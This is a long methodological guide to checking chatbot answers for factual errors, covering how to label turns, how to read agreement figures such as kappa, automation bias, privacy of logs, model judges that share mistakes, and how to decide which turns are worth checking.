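*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, and at five minutes a claim, about the pace of the two readers in HalluHard, each label would cost around $40. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers about 8 cents per item to sort short German TikTok comments, while GPT-5.2 did the same work for a tenth of a cent per item.

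A follow-up question to the user should be about something they could observe. The quiz-writer can say whether they wanted the year of the switch or the year of the vote, and whether anyone at the quiz objected.

### A labelling procedure

The work starts with a written definition of the error. "Is this a good reply?" invites one labeller to think about safety and another about style. For the dizzy father, the definition could be "Wrong if following the reply could delay care that the facts in the conversation call for". Borderline examples show where the line runs, and a doctor should approve them before anyone starts:

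| What the log shows | Label |
|---|---|
| The father felt dizzy once, on standing up, and the reply says to get up slowly and mention it at the next appointment | Right |
| The father has fallen twice, and the reply is the same | Wrong |
| The user refers to symptoms in an earlier message that is missing from the log | Cannot tell |

A pilot on a few dozen turns shows whether people read the definition the same way. In their first pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked labellers one broad question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. Agreement was 0.175, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked two narrower questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed them negatively. In a later pilot, agreement reached 0.49 on a similar scale. The labellers in that pilot had passed a qualification test,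 which may explain some of the improvement.

In the main round, at least two people should independently label the same random sample of turns. Hakimi and colleagues gave 950 comments to three people each and the other 3,800 to one person each. Labellers shouldn't know which turns are shared, and they shouldn't discuss a shared turn until everyone assigned to it has recorded a label.

The form should not mention the suspicion. A labeller who reads that a model judge flagged a turn as wrong will look for a fault, so the reviewer should also mix suspected turns with ordinary ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a related effect. People who had first checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. The form should also hide the model's name, because people judge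 the same text differently when they think they know who wrote it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports this bias in people's judgements of faulty arguments.

Labellers need an "I cannot tell" option with a box for the reason. If information is missing, the reviewer can try to restore it. If the labeller lacks the expertise, the turn can go to a specialist. If a labeller has the necessary information and expertise but still can't decide, the case should probably stay "not settled".

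Before the first label comes in, the reviewer also needs a rule for handling disagreements. A reasonable rule is to get a third label from someone who hasn't seen the others, have all three people discuss the case if it is serious, and record "not settled" if specialists still disagree.

The original labels are worth keeping after the discussion because they show where people disagreed. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people judged 115 code fixes and agreed unanimously on 81. A model judge wrongly approved 22 of the fixes, including 14 of the 34 on which people had disagreed.

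Finally, somebody should check the labellers' work. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and the labellers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. That shows they were paying attention, but not that they could spot a false fact in a relevant answer.

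### Why confident answers get through

Hosking and colleagues tested this. They instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid the instruction from the crowd workers who checked the answers. The researchers then checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
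|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance. They also weren't neutral, since they expected this result. But it is hard to explain the gap between the crowd workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% by chance or bias.

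Workers probably missed some errors because they rushed. They were told to look facts up, but the pay was 60p for two answers and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair. Rushing would explain why they missed more errors in assertive answers only if a confident tone also made them less inclined to look things up.

Later work supports this. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on length, formality and the number of citations, which can mask false statements. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. The odds of judging a correct statement accurately were 2.94 times the odds for an incorrect one. For example, if they had recognised half of the incorrect statements,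 they would have recognised about three quarters of the correct ones.

For a factual question, the labeller should see only the claim, without the chatbot's "certainly" or "it is well established that". To mark the claim "right", they should have to paste in a passage or test result that supports it. For questions about tone, harm or whether the user got what they asked for, the labeller should see the whole reply.

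### What "92% agreement" means

Suppose two people label the same 100 claims. They agree that 8 are wrong and 84 are right. They disagree on the other 8, and each person marks 4 of those as wrong.

| | B: wrong | B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: right | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 claims. But most claims are right, so two people who handed out their labels at random would also agree often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

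κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each person marks 12% of the claims "wrong" and 88% "right". By chance, both would say "wrong" 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of the time and "right" 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.44% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 78.9%. Kappa is then (0.920 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.62, which means the two people achieved 62% of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

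The 92% agreement figure can mislead readers about errors, because the labellers agreed on only half of the 16 claims that at least one of them marked as wrong. The error rate is 8% if both labellers must mark a claim as wrong, 12% if the reviewer relies on either labeller alone, and 16% if one vote is enough.

Two people could reach the same 92% agreement without agreeing on a single error. This would happen if both marked 92 of the 100 claims right and each marked a different 4 of the other 8 wrong. Chance agreement would then be 92.3% and kappa would be −0.04, slightly worse than guessing.

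Kappa is also unreliable when errors are rare, because it then depends on a handful of claims. In the worked example, a rough 95% range for kappa is 0.37 to 0.87. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had two legal annotators score AI-written summaries, warns that kappa is unstable and uninformative on its own when most items get the same rating. A report should therefore print the four counts alongside the percentage and kappa, so that readers can work out any other statistics they need.

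Studies with more than two labellers, or with scores instead of yes-or-no labels, often use *Krippendorff's alpha* to measure agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

### How often specialists disagree

Specialists differ often enough that one expert's label is weak evidence on a borderline case. HealthBench, a test of AI health advice, includes doctors' judgements on whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases, graded by 186 doctors, usually two per case. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of their judgements were that the answer met the criterion, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. If every case had had exactly two doctors, kappa, a measure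 of agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.36.

Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient doctors lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers don't explain it. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. These problems explained only about 3% of the variation, so fixing them won't make doctors agree in general. It is still worth doing, because a reviewer can add a missing message but can't resolve an open medical question.

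In law, agreement depends heavily on how much the instructions cover. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, by Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), three Thai bar examiners graded the same 15 exam answers. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers where the official grading rules were clear and −0.34 on the other five. The rules didn't cover candidates who reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

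The examiners needed one more borderline example. More careful grading wouldn't have helped, because all three were following the rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the answers. Of these, 22 came close to the majority's scores and none consistently gave the third examiner's, so a panel of model judges would have made the question look settled.

Raters usually agree more when the questions are more detailed. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who graded answers issue by issue reached an alpha of 0.87, well above the commonly recommended minimum of 0.67. Documents can also partly replace expertise. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between two raters who had the official answer and the relevant legal texts, on a task that didn't require specialist legal knowledge.

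In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had two lawyers assess 150 answers about contracts. The lawyers agreed on correctness for 77% of the answers when they scored each one as a whole on a five-point scale, and for 88% when they judged its statements one at a time. They agreed on relevance only about half the time with either method. Chance could explain much of the 88%, because answers in such data are typically fully correct more than 90% of the time. If each lawyer had passed 90% of the answers, they would have agreed on 82% by chance.

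Programmers disagree about code as well. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experts sorted AI-written code review comments into noise, valid suggestions and real bugs, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept a set of code changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The set included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those.

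METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes approved gets a score of 50%. A reviewer can set a similar baseline by mixing answers that specialists have already accepted with the chatbot's. If labellers reject a third of the accepted answers, a similar rejection rate for the chatbot is weak evidence of errors.

### When a model helps the labeller

A model can find evidence faster than a person, but people copy its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Crowd workers who researched the sentences unaided were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6%. A model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

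The workers' majority vote was more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using the majority vote for those sentences and the model's label for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave other workers different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the model had judged correctly, and did not hurt accuracy on those it had misjudged. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but workers did significantly worse than without help where it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy using majority votes from workers who saw only the evidence.

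In a later round, the more practised workers were right 82.7% of the time on their own. Showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Labels suggested by a model don't necessarily save people time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people tagged themes in community conversations, some of them with a model's suggestions. The people who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted them. The model also scored higher when graded against their labels. A reviewer who wants to test a model judge therefore needs labels from people who haven't seen its verdicts.

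Expertise reduces the copying of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

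People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received recommendations without errors scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

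A warning can help if it comes from a source other than the model that gave the answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, those who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The traffic-light rating averaged ratings from three models from different families, so it could flag errors that ChatGPT had missed. The confidence score in the experiment by Jain and colleagues came from the same model as the verdict, which may be why it didn't protect people. In both medical trials, at least some doctors saw planted errors in half their cases, far more than a good model would make, so the effects won't be the same size in ordinary labelling.

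It is safest for people to record their own label before seeing the model's findings. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when people tagged what a text reveals about its speaker. Their tags were usually right, but for many categories they found only about half of the cases, and the model found some they had missed. If a labeller changes a label after seeing the model's evidence, the reviewer should keep both labels and the reason for the change.

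### Reading private conversations

Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and colleagues, often without expecting anyone else to read it. Before showing a log to a labeller, the reviewer has to confirm that the user's consent or another legal ground allows the log to be used this way and read by that person. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, but a company's customers may have agreed only to review by its own staff, and that consent doesn't necessarily cover crowd workers hired through another firm.

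The next step is to remove anything that identifies people. Consistent placeholders work better than blanks. If "Priya" becomes "Person A" throughout, the labeller can still tell who sent the handbook to whom. Removing names is rarely enough, because a description such as "the only vet in our village" also identifies someone, and an uploaded file or an error message that contains a username may too.

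Each removal can also take away evidence. Changing the father's age from 74 to "in his seventies" probably does no harm, but without the words "blood pressure tablets" no doctor can judge the reply. A claim about a bakery's Sunday hours cannot be checked without the bakery's name and city. The HealthBench result on missing context suggests that heavy redaction will also make labellers disagree more. The form should therefore mark each gap, for example with "[medicine removed]", so that labellers can choose "I cannot tell" instead of guessing.

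Dividing the work can limit the loss. A few authorised people see the original log and check the claims that depend on names, places or account records. The other labellers see only the claim they are checking and the context needed to check it. Labellers also need a rule about outside tools, because pasting a user's message into a search engine or another company's chatbot gives it to a third party.

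Consent also affects which conversations are available. People who refuse review may be the ones asking about a diagnosis or a court case, where the chatbot's error rate could be quite different. The reviewer should report how many conversations were excluded because users refused, and state that the error rate applies only to the rest. Asking users afterwards what they meant raises the same problem, and an unexpected message also tells them that somebody has read their conversation. It is better to ask for permission to follow up before the conversation starts.

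## How far to trust a verdict, and what to do when checks disagree

A search, a tool or a person can misjudge a claim, and when errors are rare, most of the claims flagged as wrong may be right. For illustration, suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 claims picked at random, and 5% of them are wrong. The check catches 85% of the wrong claims and clears 93% of the right ones.

| | Verdict "wrong" | Verdict "right" | Total |
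|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Claims that are right | 665 | 8,835 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,090 | 8,910 | 10,000 |

Only 425 of the 1,090 "wrong" verdicts (39%) are correct. Right claims outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so although the check mistakenly flags only 7% of right claims, these false alarms outnumber the errors it catches. A "right" verdict is much more reliable, because fewer than 1% of the claims that pass are wrong. Counting the "wrong" verdicts would give an error rate of 10.9%, more than twice the true rate. The section on estimating missed errors explains how to correct for this.

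For a single claim, the same calculation is easier with odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of right claims that the check marks as wrong, here 7%. Before the check, the odds that a claim is wrong are 5 to 95, or 0.053. A "wrong" verdict multiplies these odds by 0.85/0.07, which gives 0.64, or a probability of 0.64/1.64 = 39%. A "right" verdict multiplies the original odds by 0.15/0.93.

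### What a second check adds

Suppose the reviewer sends the 1,090 flagged claims to a second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It flags 85% of the 425 real errors again, which is 361, and 7% of the 665 false alarms, which is 47. Of the 408 claims flagged by both checks, 361 are real errors, or 89%.

However, the second check clears 64 real errors, so the two together catch 72% of the errors instead of 85%. If the reviewer instead ran both checks on every claim and accepted a "wrong" verdict from either, they would catch 98% of the errors, but only 28% of the flagged claims would really be wrong. It makes sense to require a "wrong" verdict from both checks before telling a developer that a particular answer was wrong, and to accept one from either when a missed error could hurt someone and a person will look at every flagged claim anyway.

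The result also depends on how the reviewer chose the claims. The table compares random claims with claims that already looked doubtful, assuming that half of the doubtful ones are wrong and that the checks work equally well on both groups.

| Verdicts | Chance that a random claim is wrong | Chance that a doubtful claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One "wrong" | 39% | 92% |
| Two "wrong" | 89% | 99% |
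| One "wrong", one "right" | 9% | 66% |
| One "right" | 0.8% | 14% |

When two equally good checks disagree about a claim, the claim is probably right if it was chosen at random, but probably wrong if it was checked because it already looked doubtful. A reviewer should therefore record why each claim was checked.

### When both checks make the same mistake

The rise from 39% to 89% depends on the two checks making mistakes on different claims. If the second check still wrongly flags 7% of correct claims overall, but tends to flag the same ones as the first, the rise would be smaller.

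| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Real errors left | "Wrong" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (independent) | 47 | 361 | 89% |
| 25% | 166 | 361 | 68% |
| 50% | 333 | 361 | 52% |

A second check that repeated every verdict of the first would leave the figure at 39%. An independent second check would catch 64 of the 75 errors that the first check passed, but one that missed the same errors would catch none, and the reviewer would see two "right" verdicts and have no reason to look further.

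*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives a formula for this overlap. The overlap is the share of truly right claims that both checks clear, minus the share they would both clear if they were independent. In the last row of the table, both checks clear 89.5% of the right claims. Independent checks would both clear 0.93 × 0.93, or 86.5%, so the overlap is 3 percentage points. To measure it, the reviewer has to run both checks on claims with known answers.

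### Evidence that models share mistakes

Language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

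Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that gave the true answer would all be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. But neither explanation makes a second model a better check, since a claim that misleads one model will often mislead the other.

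Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking the others against its own answers. Weaker models scored too high because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong. These are older models answering exam questions without looking anything up, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a current judge with a search engine.

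Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Part of the problem may be that the human raters followed conventions missing from the instructions. If two different judges keep making the same "mistake", the reviewer should reread the definition of an error before blaming the judges.

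A judge may also be lenient towards text like its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models favoured their own output, and that of related models, even after the researchers accounted for quality. Using a judge from a different company than the chatbot is a sensible precaution, but evidence that neither model produced is better. If a model judge recalls the old Swedish rule on parental leave, a second model may well recall it too, but the text of the Act shows the current rule.

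### Faults that the judge could not see

A model judge may do worst on the errors that a chatbot of similar ability can't find in its own work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems and logic puzzles. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each. One copy reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. For example, leaving out a detail can turn a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.

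Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint like one a user might send, explaining how to fix the fault. A model then revised the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A grader given the complaint decided whether each revision had fixed the fault. A judge given the request and both revisions, but not the complaint, picked the better revision or called a tie. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than either of the two that did the revising.

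Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They used a model to remove complaints that reflected only personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

The table covers only cases where, according to the grader, the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other revision didn't. The judge should have picked the fixed answer every time.

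| Model that revised the answer | Faults | Cases | Picked the fixed answer | Picked the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Planted | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Planted | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Real | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Real | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

These figures don't measure the judge's general accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the planted faults without any feedback, so the 205 cases are mostly faults it couldn't find by itself. Many of those were also hard for the related, stronger judge. The small model failed on many easier faults, which the judge could detect.

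Other edits also hid the faults from the judge. When an original answer and its faulty copy differed in little else, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. The revisions contained many more changes. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seems to have favored the more polished writing.

Another test supports the idea of shared blind spots more directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's planted cases. Gemini picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when the small model had been able to repair the same fault without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. Some faults are harder for any model, which could explain the gap without any special link between repairing and judging. Either way, a second model is less useful to the reviewer on claims where the first is likely to fail.

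The results on real complaints are much weaker evidence. Human annotators checked the grader's decisions on whether a revision had fixed the fault, and agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real ones. A real user may be mistaken, or may write only "that's wrong" without saying what a correct answer would contain. The grader's decisions determined which cases entered the table, so some of the judge's apparent failures on real data may have been good choices, and the 34% figure should be quoted together with the kappa of 0.24.

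On the planted faults, a grader model that knew exactly what to look for agreed well with people, while a model that had to pick the better text often missed the fault. A reviewer with a specific suspicion should therefore ask the judge about that claim, in neutral words, instead of asking whether the whole answer is good.

### OpenAI's web grader

OpenAI used a model with web access to estimate how often its own models made factual errors, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The grader extracts factual claims from a response, looks for evidence on the web and marks errors as minor or major. OpenAI's results from August 2025, when the models could also browse the web, were as follows:

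| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The two columns are close for gpt-5-thinking partly because most of its errors were probably minor. It made about 7.2 correct claims per response, so 100 responses would contain roughly 34 wrong claims, but only about five of those responses would have a major error.

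OpenAI published detailed instructions only for a separate grader, which it used on public test questions, but they give an idea of how such a program works. The model o3 first lists the claims relevant to the user's prompt, each as a standalone sentence, leaving out fiction and repetitions. Other runs of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten, using up to three web searches per claim, and mark each one true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts. If the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original response, the claim doesn't count as an error. This rule is worth copying because it prevents false alarms from claims that lost their context.

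To validate the grader for ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. This gave OpenAI confidence in the grader.

Inspecting disagreements can show which side is more accurate. Suppose people and a grader give verdicts on 100 claims and disagree on 25, and an inspection finds the grader right on 18 of those and the people right on 7. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its own. On the 75 claims where the two sides agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those claims can't change the grader's lead of 11. But they can change how accurate both sides are:

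| Agreed claims on which both sides are wrong | Grader's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 82% |
| 10 | 83% | 72% |
| 20 | 73% | 62% |

Inspecting the 25 disagreements gives the same result in all three rows. It is quite likely that both sides miss some of the same errors, because people and models can both trust a plausible statement or find the same mistaken web page. To find out how many errors both sides missed, OpenAI would have had to send some of the claims on which they agreed to a better source.

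OpenAI's finding also doesn't show that the grader was usually right. A grader that marks more claims as wrong will tend to find more real errors, but it may also raise more false alarms. OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected, how often the inspectors sided with the grader, or whether they knew which verdict was the grader's. People assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the validation couldn't reveal errors in sentences from which the grader had extracted nothing.

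The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates. If the only verdicts are "right" and "wrong", the grader and the people can disagree on 25% of claims only if at least 25% were marked wrong by one or the other. The grader marked 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims as wrong, its highest rate for any of the four models. On a sample like that, people would have had to mark at least another 12.1% as wrong, and more if they also marked any of the same claims as the grader. The sample probably contained unusually many doubtful claims, or there were more than two possible verdicts. Either way, the 75% isn't the grader's accuracy on ordinary ChatGPT claims.

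The comparison between models is more convincing than the individual rates. The same grader marked o3's claims wrong nearly three times as often as gpt-5-thinking's, and grading errors alone could produce that gap only if the grader treated the two models very differently. The grader marked only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims wrong, so false alarms can make up at most 4.5% of those claims, but that figure doesn't limit how many errors the grader missed.

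### A validation can go out of date

An automated judge whose verdicts match people's on one model's work may not match them on the next model's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which AI agents do real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and people decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The center also built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, in line with the human verdicts.

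The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them but not for measuring how much of their work was good enough.

In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shapes in it, which takes software skills the agents lack. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an AI judge has the same limits as the AI workers it grades.

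A catch rate of 85% applies only to the chatbot and the kind of claims it was measured on. When the company changes the chatbot's model, the reviewer should retest the check on some of the new answers.

### Which disagreements to escalate

When two checks disagree, the reviewer should compare their evidence instead of adding a third check and taking a vote. Two model judges that rely on memory can outvote the one check that opened the right document. The following rule uses the evidence to decide what happens next:

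1. Make sure that both checks used the same wording of the claim, the same reference date and the same definition of "wrong". If they didn't, correct this and run them again.
2. If a document, calculation or system record could settle the claim directly, consult it. Its verdict stands, however many weaker checks disagree, provided that it covers the whole claim.
3. If both checks had the necessary evidence but interpreted it differently, give the evidence to a person who hasn't seen either verdict. This should be a specialist if the interpretation needs professional training, and otherwise a trained reviewer.
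4. Record "not settled" if the evidence no longer exists or the reviewer may not see it, if equally good sources conflict, if specialists still disagree, or if only the user could know the answer. Add the reason, and what would settle the claim.

Four examples from earlier sections show how the rule works.

| Disagreement | Next step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges differ on whether Swedish law sets a minimum period of work before parental leave | Better source: the Act | ChatGPT's answer was right |
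| The log shows that the chatbot sent an email, but the sent folder is empty | Better source: the mail server's records | Right or wrong if the records exist, otherwise "not settled" |
| Two reviewers differ on whether the dizzy father should have rung a doctor sooner | Specialist: a doctor who sees the whole conversation | The doctor's verdict, or "not settled" if doctors still disagree after discussing the case |
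| Two reviewers differ on whether the user wanted interest compounded monthly or yearly | None, unless the user has agreed to a follow-up question | "Not settled" |

Questions of professional judgement should go to a specialist even if several model judges give the same verdict. RAND, a research organisation, warns that model judges' verdicts differ from experts' particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

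If a "wrong" verdict is based only on the judgment of one or more models, the reviewer should treat it as a suspicion and apply step 2, even when nobody disagrees. If the verdict comes with a passage or a test result, reading that evidence is usually the easiest second check.

The reviewer should also use a better source to re-examine a random sample of the claims on which all checks agreed, and some sentences from which no check extracted a claim. A reviewer who escalates only disagreements will never find the errors that every check missed.

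## Deciding which turns to check

A chatbot may give 10,000 replies a day when its owner can check only 500. This limit is the *review budget*, which can also be set in money or hours, and choosing which turns to check is *triage*. Professional fact-checkers have the same problem and often start with the most harmful claims, as Schlichtkrull (2025) notes in *Attacks by Content*.

### When a check is worth its cost

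A turn is worth checking when

*p* × *d* × *h* × *a* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the turn contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *h* is the harm the error does if it stands, *a* is the share of that harm that a correction can still prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check. Harm and cost need the same unit, so the reviewer has to put a rough price on the harm.

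In this invented example, a chatbot answered two questions an hour ago. A parent asked how much fever medicine to give a small child, and another user asked who wrote the music for an old film.

| | Drug dose | Film trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 40% |
| Chance that the check finds it | 90% | 95% |
| Harm if it stands | £5,000 | £1 |
| Share of harm still avoidable | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented | £45 | £0.19 |
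| Cost of the check | £10 for a pharmacist | £0.50 for a reviewer |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

The film answer is 20 times as likely to be wrong. A reviewer who ranked turns by the chance of error alone would look up the composer first and might never check the dose.

The £5,000 is a guess at the average harm from a wrong dose, since most wrong doses do little harm and a few do a great deal. Dividing the cost by the other three factors gives the harm at which a check breaks even, about £1,100 for the dose and £2.63 for the film. The reviewer then only has to decide whether a wrong dose does more than £1,100 of harm on average, which is easier than estimating the exact amount.

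If a user asked about an employment contract that is missing from the log, *d* is close to zero, and a check is wasted however doubtful the answer looks. The avoidable share falls with time, because a correction next week won't help a child who took the medicine today. Checking the dose may still be worthwhile then, since the company can stop the chatbot from giving other parents the same answer. The estimate of avoidable harm should include these later users. A cheaper check can also change the decision. The film answer is worth checking with a program that costs a penny, even if the program finds only half of the errors.

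If the budget doesn't cover every turn that passes this test, the reviewer should rank turns by the harm prevented per pound spent, which is *pdha*/*c*. This is £4.50 for the dose and £0.38 for the film. False alarms can also do harm, such as frightening a parent who gave the right dose, and the reviewer can add an amount for this to *c*.

### Repeated answers

The topic usually gives a fair idea of how much harm an error would do, but the chance of error is harder to estimate. Researchers have tried many warning signals and usually score them by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect signal scores 100%.

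One such signal is disagreement between repeated answers. If a reviewer asks the chatbot ten times when Sweden switched to right-hand traffic and gets 1967 six times and 1963 four times, the model's knowledge is shaky and the logged answer deserves a check. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, tests whether the new answers support or contradict the original. *Semantic entropy*, which became prominent in 2023 and 2024, groups the answers by meaning and computes

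*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. A six-to-four split gives 0.67, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0.

If the model gives 1963 all ten times, the entropy is also 0 and the error goes undetected. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer repeated it. Semantic entropy scored 82% to 92% on other errors but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

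Larger models made far fewer errors that vary between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, which stay the same across answers. Tan and colleagues could not test whether this holds for current models. If it does, comparing repeated answers will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

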